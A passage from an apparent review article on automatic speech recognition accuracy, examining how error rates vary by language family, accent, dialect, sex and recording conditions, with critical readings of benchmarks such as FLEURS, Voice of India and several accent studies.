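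Keren and colleagues confirm part of this. They write that their scores by language are "largely determined by the broad language coverage of MMS-lab", and they warn readers not to compare results from different collections, giving MMS-Lab as an example. But they don't explain why the Amazon basin did so well when they discuss the groupings, so the explanation remains an inference. Spelling may also help, since many Amazonian languages have recent Latin-alphabet spellings that follow pronunciation closely. Comparing the groupings on MMS-Lab alone would show how much of the gap remains when the material is the same.

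A low error rate on New Testament readings is weak evidence that a system handles other speech well. Keren and colleagues trained a smaller model on MMS-Lab alone, which includes every language in FLEURS. Its CER on FLEURS was 35.7%, compared with 12.0% for a model of the same size trained on all the collections. The full Omnilingual system was trained on many kinds of recording in other languages, so it should adapt better than the MMS-Lab model did. Even so, its CER for an Amazonian language could be 2% on scripture and much higher on conversation.

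### The same sentences in forty languages

*Understanding Multilingual ASR Systems* (Gonzalez, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper large-v2 and the second version of SeamlessM4T on 40 languages from FLEURS. Using this single collection avoids the problem of mixed material, because everyone reads translations of the same sentences. The mean word error rate (WER) was 33% for Whisper and 25% for SeamlessM4T, which did better in every language except Korean, Serbian and Swedish.

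The family averages ranged from 13% for Austronesian languages with SeamlessM4T to 55% for Dravidian languages with Whisper. These figures come from different systems, so the 42-point difference is not the gap between the two families on either system.

They also seem to describe one language each. The study's list of recordings includes 39 languages, 29 of them Indo-European. Indonesian is the only Austronesian language, Tamil is the only Dravidian one, and Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese are each the only one from their group. The rest are three Uralic languages, Arabic and Hebrew. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that a language's family influences accuracy, but with only one Dravidian language, they can't separate the effect of the family from that of Tamil itself.

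The 55% also depends on how the text was normalised before scoring, which Gonzalez and colleagues don't describe. Whisper's basic normaliser deletes Tamil vowel signs, which can lower a Tamil WER by tens of points. Different normalisation could therefore explain much of the gap between the 55% and the 16.1% that Radford and colleagues reported for the same model on Common Voice.

Word length also raises Tamil's error rate. Based on the study's counts of words and recordings, an average recording has about 16 words in Tamil and 24 in Hindi, so each wrong word adds more to Tamil's WER. Word length can't fully explain Tamil's result, because Finnish recordings average only 15 words, yet the Uralic languages had error rates much closer to the Indo-European ones.

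Gonzalez and colleagues also clustered the families by estimated error rate. For both systems, Dravidian was far from Indo-European, and Austronesian was next to Austroasiatic. The method groups families with similar error rates, whatever the reason for the similarity, so the second result may show only that the systems did about equally well on Indonesian and Vietnamese. The researchers read too much into the clusters when they see a broad match with the languages' ancestry and suggest that the models may have learned something about linguistic structure.

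### Five hours of training in each language

Grosman, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Pre-trained wav2vec2-based Models*, used the same amount of transcribed speech for each of 18 languages. They took models that other researchers had pre-trained on audio and fine-tuned each one separately for every language, using five hours of Common Voice recordings per language. They repeated this three times with different random selections of recordings. All the models had about 300 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

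Four of the models were pre-trained on multiple languages. The table gives test results for two of them, XLS-R and UniSpeech-ML. XLS-R was pre-trained on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages, and UniSpeech-ML on about 2,000 hours in English, French, Italian and Spanish.

| Family | Languages tested | CER, XLS-R | CER, UniSpeech-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uralic | Estonian | 5.9% | 12.3% |
| Indo-European | 12 languages | 7.2% | 10.5% |
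| Austronesian | Indonesian | 9.2% | 10.9% |
| Afro-Asiatic | Arabic | 19.5% | 22.1% |
| Kra-Dai | Thai | 27.8% | 30.4% |
| Japonic | Japanese | 58.9% | 43.2% |
| Sino-Tibetan | Chinese | 60.7% | 35.7% |

Indo-European languages had a lower average CER than the other six languages with all four models. For XLS-R, the averages were 7.2% and 30.3%. Japanese and Chinese had the highest error rates, but they have far more characters than the other languages, and five hours of speech contains few examples of most of those characters. Their characters are also larger units than letters. Without these two languages, the XLS-R average for the non-Indo-European group falls to 15.6%, and the gap shrinks from 23.1 points to 8.4.

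Grosman and colleagues report that the smaller gap is still statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.001 for XLS-R. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ.) Their test gives about that value if the three training runs for each language count as separate observations. But training three times on Thai provides no information about other languages. If each language counts once, the same test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.07, above their threshold of 0.05. With Japanese and Chinese included, the p-value is about 0.01.

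The study gives only weak evidence of a general Indo-European advantage. Without Japanese and Chinese, the comparison group has just four languages, and only Arabic and Thai did clearly worse than the Indo-European ones. The researchers describe their findings as more robust for Indo-European than for other families, because few non-Indo-European languages had five hours of recordings. They suggest that the gap may reflect the larger and more varied share of Indo-European speech in the pre-training audio, an imbalance their design left in place.

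The Sino-Tibetan results show how much the choice of languages matters. The family's average is 60.7% with XLS-R, which Grosman and colleagues tested only on Chinese, but 8.2% in the Omnilingual results, where Keren and colleagues averaged 65 languages. The Omnilingual system covers many Sino-Tibetan languages with Latin alphabets, such as Hakha Chin and Kachin. It also uses a much larger model with more training speech.

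### Differences within families

Even an average over many languages may describe few of them well. With XLS-R, the CER for Indo-European languages ranged from 4.1% for Polish to 14.3% for English. English had a higher CER than Estonian and Indonesian, and it had the highest CER of the Indo-European languages with three of the four multilingual models.

Keren and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals, a measure of statistical uncertainty, for the groupings in a smaller model with a CTC decoder. These are some of them:

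| Grouping | Mean CER, smaller model |
|---|---|
| Afro-Asiatic | 18.1% ± 3.2 |
| Sino-Tibetan | 14.9% ± 5.0 |
| Indo-European | 14.4% ± 2.0 |
| Dravidian | 13.7% ± 7.9 |
| Caucasus | 13.6% ± 5.1 |
| Amazon basin | 4.3% ± 0.5 |

The gap between the Amazon basin and Indo-European averages can't be due to chance, though it could still be due to the choice of test recordings. The Dravidian average is much less certain, with an interval from about 6% to 22%. That interval includes the averages of 11 of the other 13 groupings, so these results don't show whether recognition is better or worse for Dravidian languages than for Indo-European ones.

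The intervals also allow a rough estimate of how much languages differ within a grouping. If the Indo-European interval covers the same 209 languages as before, their CERs have a standard deviation of about 15 points, which is more than the 13.7-point gap between the averages of the best and worst groupings. Knowing that a language is Indo-European therefore does little to predict how well this model will transcribe it.

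The order can also change with the model. The Caucasus grouping had the ninth-lowest CER of the 14 with the smaller model and the third-lowest, averaging 3.9%, with the largest. Writing systems may be part of the reason. Keren and colleagues found that models with a CTC decoder often write a language in the wrong script. Their larger decoder mostly avoids this when the user specifies the language and script.

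Finally, the table of 14 groupings omits the languages that Keren and colleagues couldn't place in any of them. The smaller model's results include a row for miscellaneous languages, presumably the same ones, with an average CER of 24.6%. This is higher than the average for any grouping, so the comparison of families probably leaves out many of the languages that the system transcribes worst.

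## What do audits of everyday speech find?

Most of the tests described so far use sentences read aloud. Audits of natural speech find higher error rates, and some systems that do passably on read sentences fail almost completely on phone calls. These audits also find large gaps within language families. In the main Indian audit, the best system as of April 2026 got 5% of words wrong in Hindi and 25% in Maithili, although both languages are Indo-Aryan. The average gap between Indo-Aryan and Dravidian languages was only 4 percentage points.

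### Phone calls from 675 districts

*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 536 hours of unscripted phone conversation in 15 languages. The audit is a joint project of Josh Talks, an Indian media company, and AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The 36,691 paid contributors talked in pairs about everyday topics, often on cheap phones with unstable connections. Software cut the calls into 306,230 clips averaging about six seconds.

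Speech collections tend to over-represent cities, where speakers are easy to recruit. To avoid this, the researchers grouped districts with similar dialects into 139 clusters and gave each cluster a share of the recordings in line with its population in the 2011 census.

Within each cluster, however, the researchers favoured clips with rare words. They gave a weight of 50 to words that occurred at most 100 times and 0.5 to words that occurred more than 1,000 times, and prioritised clips with a high average weight. The test therefore contains more unusual vocabulary than ordinary calls do, which probably raises error rates. They also dropped the worst-sounding clips and any that language-identification software assigned to another language, which probably lowers error rates. That software may have rejected some of the speech furthest from the standard language.

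The scores are orthographically informed word error rates (OIWER), which accept every listed spelling of a word. Gemini 3 Flash drafted and pruned the lists. When at least four of the eight best systems agreed on a word missing from a list, the researchers flagged it, and people reviewed the flagged words that differed most in meaning. In Josh Talks' *Building Voice of India* (2026), the name of the actor Amitabh Bachchan has 48 accepted versions, in Devanagari and Latin letters.

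The core of the test set is private because developers could train on a public one and raise their scores without improving their systems. The protection is incomplete, since testing a commercial service requires sending it the audio, though not the transcripts. Keeping the core private also makes it harder for outsiders to check the transcripts.

### Results in fifteen languages

These are the April results for three of the eight systems that covered every language. Sarvam Audio, from the Indian company Sarvam, had the lowest average.

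| Language | Family or branch | Sarvam Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | Omnilingual ASR, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Indo-Aryan | 5.0% | 6.0% | 13.7% |
| Bengali | Indo-Aryan | 6.1% | 8.5% | 22.8% |
| Urdu | Indo-Aryan | 7.0% | 9.1% | 16.0% |
| Marathi | Indo-Aryan | 9.4% | 10.7% | 26.3% |
| Punjabi | Indo-Aryan | 11.2% | 14.4% | 33.3% |
| Assamese | Indo-Aryan | 12.7% | 20.1% | 25.3% |
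| Gujarati | Indo-Aryan | 12.8% | 15.8% | 34.1% |
| Odia | Indo-Aryan | 14.0% | 20.9% | 72.6% |
| Tamil | Dravidian | 14.2% | 15.7% | 43.1% |
| Kannada | Dravidian | 16.3% | 19.9% | 39.2% |
| Chhattisgarhi | Indo-Aryan | 17.6% | 17.2% | 26.3% |
| Telugu | Dravidian | 18.2% | 21.9% | 50.7% |
| Malayalam | Dravidian | 18.9% | 21.7% | 52.0% |
| Bhojpuri | Indo-Aryan | 20.9% | 18.4% | 31.4% |
| Maithili | Indo-Aryan | 24.8% | 25.6% | 48.2% |

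Sarvam Audio's error rate averages 16.9% on the four Dravidian languages and 12.9% on the eleven Indo-Aryan ones. That gap depends heavily on which Indo-Aryan languages are in the test. If Hindi and Bengali were the only ones, it would be about 11 points. With only Chhattisgarhi, Bhojpuri and Maithili, which average 21.1%, the Dravidian languages would have the lower error rate by about 4 points.

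Bhojpuri, Maithili and Chhattisgarhi are spoken in regions next to the Hindi heartland, and people usually write them in Devanagari, as they do Hindi. Neither family nor script can explain why Sarvam Audio makes four or five times as many errors per word in Bhojpuri and Maithili as in Hindi. An obvious difference is that Hindi has higher standing, as a language of government, schooling and national broadcasting. India's census counts Bhojpuri, with about 50 million speakers, as a form of Hindi. Some of the speech recognition systems had no setting for Bhojpuri or Chhattisgarhi and no way to name them in a prompt, so the researchers had to set those systems to Hindi. A language's standing within its family can therefore matter more for accuracy than the family it belongs to.

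The Omnilingual column also reverses a result from the previous section. On Keren and colleagues' own tests, their largest model had a slightly lower average character error rate in Dravidian languages than in Indo-European ones. On Indian phone calls, its OIWER averages 46% in Dravidian languages and 32% in Indo-Aryan ones. Part of the reversal comes from counting words instead of characters, since Dravidian words are long. But the reversal is also consistent with the choice of recordings having largely determined the earlier ranking.

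The difficulty of the recordings also varies by language here. Amazon's service got 18.7% of words wrong in clips shorter than two seconds and 10.5% in clips longer than five, because short clips give little context. Telugu clips average 4.7 seconds and Hindi clips 7.7, so some of Telugu's higher error rate may come from how the calls were cut into clips. Sound quality matters just as much. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 13.4% on the best-sounding quarter of the clips and 23.4% on the worst-sounding quarter.

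### Is a 20% error rate usable?

Bhogale and colleagues mark every score above 20%, which they call "a threshold often associated with practical usability". In April, no system stayed below 20% in all 15 languages. Sarvam Audio came closest, exceeding 20% only in Bhojpuri and Maithili.

The 20% threshold comes with no citation, and no single figure could suit every use. Suppose someone dictates ten-word messages, and each word is wrong independently of the others. At Sarvam Audio's error rates, about 60% of Hindi messages and 6% of Maithili messages would need no correction, compared with 11% at the 20% threshold. Errors cluster in practice, so more messages would be free of them, but a system just under the threshold would still be tiresome for dictation. It might be good enough for finding the right call in an archive.

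The threshold also doesn't account for which words are wrong. Josh Talks' *How Well Does Microsoft Speech-to-Text Understand Indian Speech?* (2026) examined 45,008 spoken negations in eight languages. Microsoft's service omitted 6.0% of them and replaced another 10.8% with a different word. In one Hindi clip, "they cannot give them even a little attention" became a statement that they can. Sarvam Audio, whose overall error rate in these languages was 8.4%, omitted or replaced 4.9% of negations. Microsoft's service also wrote clock times in more than 3,200 clips where nobody mentioned a time, for example by turning the Tamil for "a minute" into "1:00". A scoring program counts each of these errors as one or two wrong words, the same as a harmless slip.

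### Error rates above 100%

AssemblyAI's Universal model had an error rate above 100% in six languages, which is worse than a blank transcript would score. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini Transcribe had an error rate of 19.6% in Hindi but 167.8% in Malayalam and 295.9% in Gujarati, or about three errors for every word spoken. Bhogale and colleagues attribute these high rates to failed language detection and invented text. Josh Talks found that Whisper large-v3 Turbo transcribed the two-second clip of Amitabh Bachchan's name as "I m not a cent" and xAI's Grok transcribed it as "I am David Chen".

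Writing in the wrong script also raises error rates. In Josh Talks' *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026), ElevenLabs' recogniser transcribed 7% of Urdu clips in Devanagari, and those clips accounted for 52% of its Urdu errors. Converting those transcripts to the Urdu script, with no other correction, lowered the Urdu error rate by 7.6 points. The same conversion hardly helped in Gujarati, Punjabi or Odia, where the system had mostly got the words wrong as well. An Urdu speaker who doesn't read Devanagari can't use even a correct transcript in that script until someone converts it.

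### Districts, gender and income

Bhogale and colleagues also averaged the error rates of four systems in each district. The averages ranged from about 4% in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, to about 44% in Mannarakkat, in Kerala. Much of this spread must come from language, since most people speak Hindi in Nainital and Malayalam in Mannarakkat.

Gorakhpur, a district in the Bhojpuri-speaking east of Uttar Pradesh, shows how much language can contribute to error rates. Josh Talks reports an average error rate of 38.5% for the district, but when people from Gorakhpur spoke Hindi, ElevenLabs' recogniser had an error rate of only 5.8%. The figures come from different systems, but the size of the gap suggests that the Bhojpuri recordings account for most of the district's errors.

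Comparing speakers of a single language shows the effect of place more clearly. Josh Talks compared Hindi speakers from 238 districts and found that ElevenLabs' error rate ranged from 2.4% to 12.1%. Some districts had only about 20 clips, so one or two unclear speakers could produce an extreme rate. Chance is a less likely explanation for the pattern around Delhi. In six districts there where people speak Haryanvi, a relative of Hindi, ElevenLabs' error rate was at least 3.4 percentage points higher than the best system's on the same clips. In Sonipat, which had 133 clips, ElevenLabs' rate was 9.5%.

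The highest regional error rates were among people living outside their language's home region. For example, Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu had error rates of 55% to 65%. Only 349 Chhattisgarhi speakers took part in the whole audit, so this result probably comes from very few people.

Women's speech had lower error rates than men's. The researchers put the gap at 3.1% to 4.3% and call it small, while Josh Talks puts it at 19% to 21% and calls it too large to ignore. The figures agree if the first range is in percentage points and the second is relative, since 3 or 4 points is about a fifth of a typical error rate here. The gap would then be about as large as the one between the two family averages for Sarvam Audio. Josh Talks attributes the gap to training data with too many female voices, but nobody has tested this. Josh Talks also says that men and women said identical things, which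 can't be right for unscripted calls, so differences in what they talked about may have contributed.

Error rates varied little by income and were slightly higher for higher earners, possibly because they mix more English into their speech. But everyone in the audit had a phone, an internet connection and some contact with Josh Talks' online community, so the poorest speakers are probably missing from the sample.

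### How the ranking differs from FLEURS

Josh Talks compared six systems' Tamil scores on the read sentences of FLEURS with their scores on the phone calls.

| System | FLEURS, WER | Voice of India, OIWER |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.4% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 19.9% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 13.8% | 20.4% |
| Sarvam Audio | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 18.6% | 64.2% |
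| Deepgram Nova 3 | 24.3% | 67.8% |

Josh Talks reports that four of these systems fell three or four places and that Gemini 3 Pro fell two. Most of that is an artefact, because Josh Talks ranked them among six systems on FLEURS but among a larger group on the phone calls. Among the same six, Sarvam Audio moves from fourth to first and the other five stay in the same order.

From FLEURS to the phone calls, the gaps between systems change far more than their ranking does. GPT-4o Transcribe trails the best system by about 7 points on FLEURS and by 50 on the phone calls. Someone choosing a system by its FLEURS score would have no warning of the larger gap.

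Bhogale and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned their systems to FLEURS, which has been public since 2022. Their comparison can't establish that, because the two tests also differ in speaking style, sound quality and scoring. Testing the systems on a private set of read sentences would be a better check. If they did worse on those than on FLEURS, tuning would be the likely reason.

### A tested system that drafted transcripts

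People made the reference transcripts by correcting machine drafts in several rounds. For 11 languages, the drafts came from versions of Whisper that the researchers had fine-tuned. For Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili, they came from Indic Conformer, AI4Bharat's own open model, which was also one of the 14 systems under test. People who correct a draft may leave a doubtful word as it is, which would favour the system that produced the draft.

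The published scores are consistent with such a bias. Indic Conformer beat Gemini 3 Pro in exactly those four languages and lost to it in the other 11. Its error rate was on average 8% higher than Sarvam Audio's in the four languages and 49% higher in the rest. But the researchers may have chosen Indic Conformer for these languages because it was already good at them, which would also explain the scores. Having people transcribe a sample from scratch would show which explanation is right. If the drafts did influence the transcripts, other systems' error rates in these languages are too high, including Sarvam Audio's 24.8% in Maithili.

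Overall rankings are also flawed because systems support different languages. Josh Talks pools results from only the languages each system supports, so a system is not penalized for leaving out a difficult one. In August 2026, Microsoft's standard service supported only eight of the 15 languages, and the missing ones included Telugu, Kannada and Gujarati. For speakers of those languages, the lack of service matters more than an error rate.

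### Newer systems

By August 2026, one system, Bodhan AI's *Indic-Transcribe-core*, was well below the 20% threshold in all 15 languages. Its model card gives an average error rate of 8.7% on Voice of India, with 3.5% for Hindi and a worst result of 13.6% for Chhattisgarhi. The four Dravidian languages average 9.8% and the eleven Indo-Aryan ones 8.3%, so the gap between the families is down to 1.5 points, though error rates within Indo-Aryan still differ by about 10 points.

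Some of the improvement since April may come from changes in scoring. In the August table that includes the new model, Indic Conformer's average error rate is 15.1%, down from 19.0% in April. Scores also differ between reports from the same month. Indic Conformer's error rate for Malayalam is 20.9% in Josh Talks' report on Microsoft and 28.2% in its report on ElevenLabs. Differences of a few points between systems therefore mean little unless the scores come from the same table.

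Bodhan AI developed the model with AI4Bharat, which also helped build the benchmark. Business Today's *From Hindi to regional accents* (2026) reports that Mitesh Khapra, a senior member of the Voice of India team, introduced the Indic-Transcribe models. A group that knows how a test was made can more easily build a system that does well on it, though this overlap doesn't make the scores wrong.

Companies have since released several more systems. Sarvam's Saaras V4 covers 22 Indian languages, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam AI Saaras V4* (2026). Prokerala's *Meta launches 'Muse Voice Transcribe' with native support for five Indian languages* (2026) reports that Meta trained the model on more than 70 languages but had validated only 25, five of them Indian, when it launched in September. In October, the Indian lab Chariot announced a live transcription model that beat every rival the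 lab tested in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, according to Odisha Diary's *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google, ElevenLabs* (2026).

Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* was probably the most accurate commercial service with broad language coverage at the start of December. It covers 65 languages, less than 1% of the world's total. Its average word error rate on FLEURS is 4.5%, lower than those of the latest models from Google, OpenAI and ElevenLabs. It also ranks first on an independent test of unscripted conversation in 21 languages. Neither ranking shows how accurate it is in its weakest language.

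### African languages

Audits of natural speech in African languages are newer, and they are commonly hampered by recordings that differ in style from one language to the next. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) covers 13 languages. Of the 12 main collections of recordings it lists, eight contain only read speech. The Zulu, Xhosa and Afrikaans recordings are all read, while those in Akan and Bemba are all conversational. Zulu and Bemba are both Bantu languages, so a lower error rate for Zulu would not be evidence of a gap between language families, and it might be due entirely to the difference in speaking style.

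Two audits avoid most of this problem by using unscripted speech in every language. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) tested and adapted recognisers on spontaneous speech in 19 African languages. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) scored systems separately in ten sectors, including health, finance, government and agriculture. It also tested numbers and names separately, since a wrong drug dose or surname can do more harm than many other errors.

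The systems tested in AfriVox-v2 include Gemini 3 Flash, the Omnilingual models with a CTC decoder, and Sahara-v2. Awobade and colleagues conclude that current systems generalise poorly to specialised and noisy African speech. All three researchers work for Intron, the company that makes Sahara, so this audit, like Voice of India, comes partly from people whose own system was tested.

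## Do the gaps remain when everyone speaks the same language?

Gaps between groups of speakers remain when everyone speaks English, though they are usually smaller than the gaps between languages. In most collections of recordings, recognisers make more errors when the speaker's first language is distantly related or unrelated to English. It is unclear how much of this comes from the first language itself, because these speakers may also be less fluent in English and some groups in the studies contain only one person.

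Comparing accents in English avoids most of the scoring problems that affect comparisons between languages. The script, the normaliser and the typical word length are the same for everyone. In the Speech Accent Archive, every speaker even reads the same short paragraph, which begins "Please call Stella". If Vietnamese speakers have a higher word error rate (WER) than German speakers on that paragraph, long words and variant spellings can't be the reason.

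This design can't show how well a system transcribes Vietnamese. People with a Vietnamese accent carry some sounds and rhythms from Vietnamese into English, but they may also hesitate or mispronounce an unfamiliar word, which they would seldom do in their own language. Recognisers are also usually trained on far more English than Vietnamese. A system could therefore transcribe Vietnamese-accented English badly and Vietnamese well, or the reverse.

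### Distance from English

*Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Cheng, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) tests whether recognition errors on English speech rise with the distance between English and the speaker's first language. The paper measures distance with a published score that runs from 0 for identical languages to 100 for unrelated ones. It tests two sizes of Whisper, and NVIDIA's Parakeet and Canary, on six collections of English speech.

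Error generally rose with distance in five of the six collections. The relationship was clearest in the Speech Accent Archive. It was weak in a collection of spontaneous conversations with background noise and in a collection of African-accented speech that includes medical vocabulary. Distance explained between 1% and 56% of the variation in error, depending on the collection and the model.

Cheng and colleagues then analysed all six collections together with a Tweedie mixed-effects model. The Tweedie distribution suits error rates because it allows for many exact zeros, from perfect transcripts, alongside a wide range of positive values. For observation *i* in collection *g*, the expected WER is $\mu_{gi}$, where

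$$\log \mu_{gi} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + u_g$$

Here $x_i$ is the distance of the speaker's first language from English, and $u_g$ raises or lowers the error rate for a whole collection. Without $u_g$, we could mistake errors caused by a noisy collection for an effect of distance.

For the small Whisper model, $\beta_1$ was 0.410, so one unit of distance multiplies the expected WER by $e^{0.41}$, or about 1.5. That unit must be the whole range of distances, because if it were one point on the 100-point scale, a difference of ten points would multiply the WER by about 60. If native English speakers have a WER of 10%, the expected WER for speakers of the most distant languages is therefore about 15%. The effect was also positive for the other three systems.

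The estimate is less precise than its standard error of 0.016 implies, because the analysis adjusts for the collection but not for the speaker or the first language. One collection, L2-ARCTIC, supplied 26,867 recordings from only 24 people with six first languages. Thousands of recordings of the same few people provide little information about other speakers of their languages.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how far each recording's vector was from the average for native English speakers at every layer of each model. In Whisper, this distance began to correlate clearly with the relatedness score in the early to middle layers. Recordings also clustered by the speaker's first language, more distinctly in deeper layers. The models therefore retain information about accent that isn't needed to transcribe the words.

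The clusters may not cause the errors. Canary's vectors also track the relatedness score closely, but they track Canary's error rates less closely. Some of the separation between clusters could come from differences in microphones and rooms, because the researchers averaged native speakers across all the collections.

Fair-Speech was the only one of the six collections in which error fell with distance. All its speakers were recruited in the United States, and many of the non-native ones may sound much like Americans. Four listeners who tried to tell native from non-native speakers were right 58.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

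A reanalysis in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason why error can appear to fall as speakers' first languages get more distant from English. With all three models tested, Black native English speakers had a higher error rate than any other group defined by first language and ethnicity. Native speakers have a distance of zero, so high error rates among some of them can produce this pattern.

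### Tone or distance?

Roll and Graham (*Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, 2025) tested ten systems on more than 300 varieties of English. They grouped non-native speakers by how their first language uses pitch and stress. With an earlier version of Canary, the average word error rate was about 10% for those whose first language was tonal, such as Mandarin or Vietnamese, and about 5.5% for those whose first language has stress accents.

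Tone may not be the cause. Most of the tonal languages that Roll and Graham discuss belong to the Sino-Tibetan, Austroasiatic and Tai-Kadai families, which are unrelated to English. Many also allow few consonants at the end of a syllable, which makes English words like "asked" hard to pronounce. A better test would compare the English of Vietnamese and Khmer speakers, because the two languages are related but only Vietnamese is tonal.

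Roll and Graham also argue that the gap between native and non-native speakers widens as models improve. But in their results for the Speech Accent Archive, whether the gap widens depends on how one measures it.

| Model | WER, native | WER, non-native | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 3.6% | 11.9% | 8.3 points | 3.3 |
| Whisper small | 1.3% | 5.6% | 4.3 points | 4.3 |
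| Whisper medium | 1.0% | 4.6% | 3.6 points | 4.6 |
| Whisper large | 0.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 points | 4.7 |
| Canary-1B | 0.8% | 4.0% | 3.2 points | 5.0 |

The tiny Whisper model got about twelve words per hundred wrong for non-native speakers, and the large model got four wrong. The ratio of non-native to native error rates rose only because the native rate fell by a larger proportion.

Roll and Graham emphasise larger gaps. Averaged across collections, Whisper medium's error rate was 504% higher for non-native speakers than for native speakers. But the native speakers were reading prepared text, while some of the learners were taking speaking tests, so the average mixes the effects of accent and task. In Common Voice, where both groups read sentences aloud at home, most of the models Roll and Graham tested had nearly the same error rate for native and non-native speakers.

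### Fluency and recording conditions

Fluency has a large effect of its own. Sun, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR*, tested the small Whisper model on learners graded by the CEFR, a European scale of language ability. The WER was nearly 17% at A2, an elementary level, and under 8% at C1, an advanced one. This gap is larger than the one Cheng and colleagues' analysis predicts between native speakers and speakers of the most distant languages. More than half of the errors were insertions and deletions, which Sun and colleagues attribute largely to pauses, hesitations and filler words.

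Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Roll and Graham adjusted for proficiency. If the Mandarin speakers in their datasets were on average less fluent than the German speakers, fluency accounts for part of the apparent effect of first language. First language and fluency are hard to separate completely, since a language very different from one's own usually takes longer to learn. Comparing speakers at the same CEFR level would at least show how much of the gap remains when proficiency is similar.

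How a recording is processed can also change the gap. *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026) compares tools that remove scanner noise from recordings of 48 native and 27 non-native English speakers. With one recogniser, the gap between the groups was 2.7 points after one tool cleaned the audio and 6.9 points after another. The speakers and their words were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the tool alone.

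*False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) reports no significant difference in word error rate between monolingual and multilingual English speakers in the UK across three recognisers (p = 0.14). But two of the three did worse on Somali speakers, so the overall result may hide a gap for that group.

### Do newer systems close the gap?

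*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, it compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap across all the systems ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented readings from *The Little Prince*.

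The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of them, which covers accents of Britain and Ireland, it widened again with the latest releases, and Omnilingual ASR's gap was back at the average for the whole period. With only 16 systems, a moderate decline could easily fail to reach significance, so the other six results don't rule out improvement.

Metzger and colleagues also found that some accents did far worse with a newer system than with the one before it. The largest increase in WER was 65 points, for speech with a Nkore accent, between Whisper large-v2 and MMS. Nkore, also called Runyankore, is a Bantu language of Uganda.

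The Runyankore result probably describes one person. The recordings come from a collection called ALLSSTAR, and *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* (Bradlow, 2021) lists only one Runyankore speaker among the 98 non-native speakers taken from it. The table combines Bradlow's speaker counts with the increases that Metzger and colleagues report.

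| ALLSSTAR material | Accent | Speakers | Rise in WER, Whisper large-v2 to MMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 4 | 7 points |
| Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 11 | 9 points |
| Short sentences, list 1 | Nkore | 1 | 45 points |
| Short sentences, list 2 | Nkore | 1 | 65 points |

The two very large increases both come from the accent with one speaker. Choosing the worst of about 22 accents also tends to pick out small groups, because one hard-to-transcribe speaker can determine a small group's average. Personal habits matter as well as first language. Bradlow, Kim and Blasingame (2017), in *Language-independent talker-specificity in first-language and second-language speech production*, found that people who speak quickly in their first language also tend to speak quickly in English.

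Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers that a comparison needs in each group:

$$n > \frac{2(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

δ is the gap to be detected, σ is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers, and the two *z* values depend on the risks of a false alarm and a missed gap that researchers accept. To detect a 10-point gap when σ is 15 points, with the usual risks of 5% and 20%, they need about 35 speakers per group. Recording each person for longer helps only a little, because it doesn't reduce the differences between people. A 65-point gap would need far fewer speakers, but researchers can't estimate σ from only one.

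The standard accent can be represented by just as little data. In the only set of unscripted speech, the American baseline is a single recording that one of the researchers made of their own voice.

MMS is an unusual successor to Whisper because Meta built it to cover more languages, not to improve English. Its errors often look like phonetic spelling. For example, it transcribed one Vietnamese speaker's "without a doubt" as "wit dou a doubt". Someone who replaced Whisper with MMS would still have lost accuracy, and might not have learned this from the developers' published tests. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 uses of English test sets in the systems' technical reports, and only 12 of those uses involved a set designed to include varied accents.

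An experiment by Sun and colleagues shows how an overall average can obscure a drop in accuracy for a small group. Fine-tuning Whisper on learners' speech lowered the overall word error rate from 10.2% to 9.2%, but raised it by about a fifth for A2 speakers, who contributed only 2.7% of the words in the collection. In one test, the fine-tuned model inserted 295 words into these speakers' transcripts, and 224 of them were "and".

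### Men, women and dialects in other languages

Gaps between speakers of one language also occur outside English. *Group Fairness in Multilingual Speech Recognition Models* (van Zee, van Zee and Søgaard, 2024) compared error rates for men and women in many languages, testing Whisper and MMS on Common Voice and on speeches from the European Parliament. It found a significant gap between the sexes in 29% of 651 experiments. Women had the higher error rate in 11% of all experiments and men in 17%. Chance alone would produce a significant gap in about 5% of experiments at the usual threshold, so many of these gaps are probably real, but they don't consistently favour one sex.

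The relative gap grew with model size, as it did for non-native speakers in Roll and Graham's results. Larger Whisper models had lower error rates for all seven Spanish dialects that van Zee and colleagues tested, but speakers of River Plate Spanish, from Argentina and Uruguay, remained at a disadvantage at every size. These findings cover models from 2022 and 2023.

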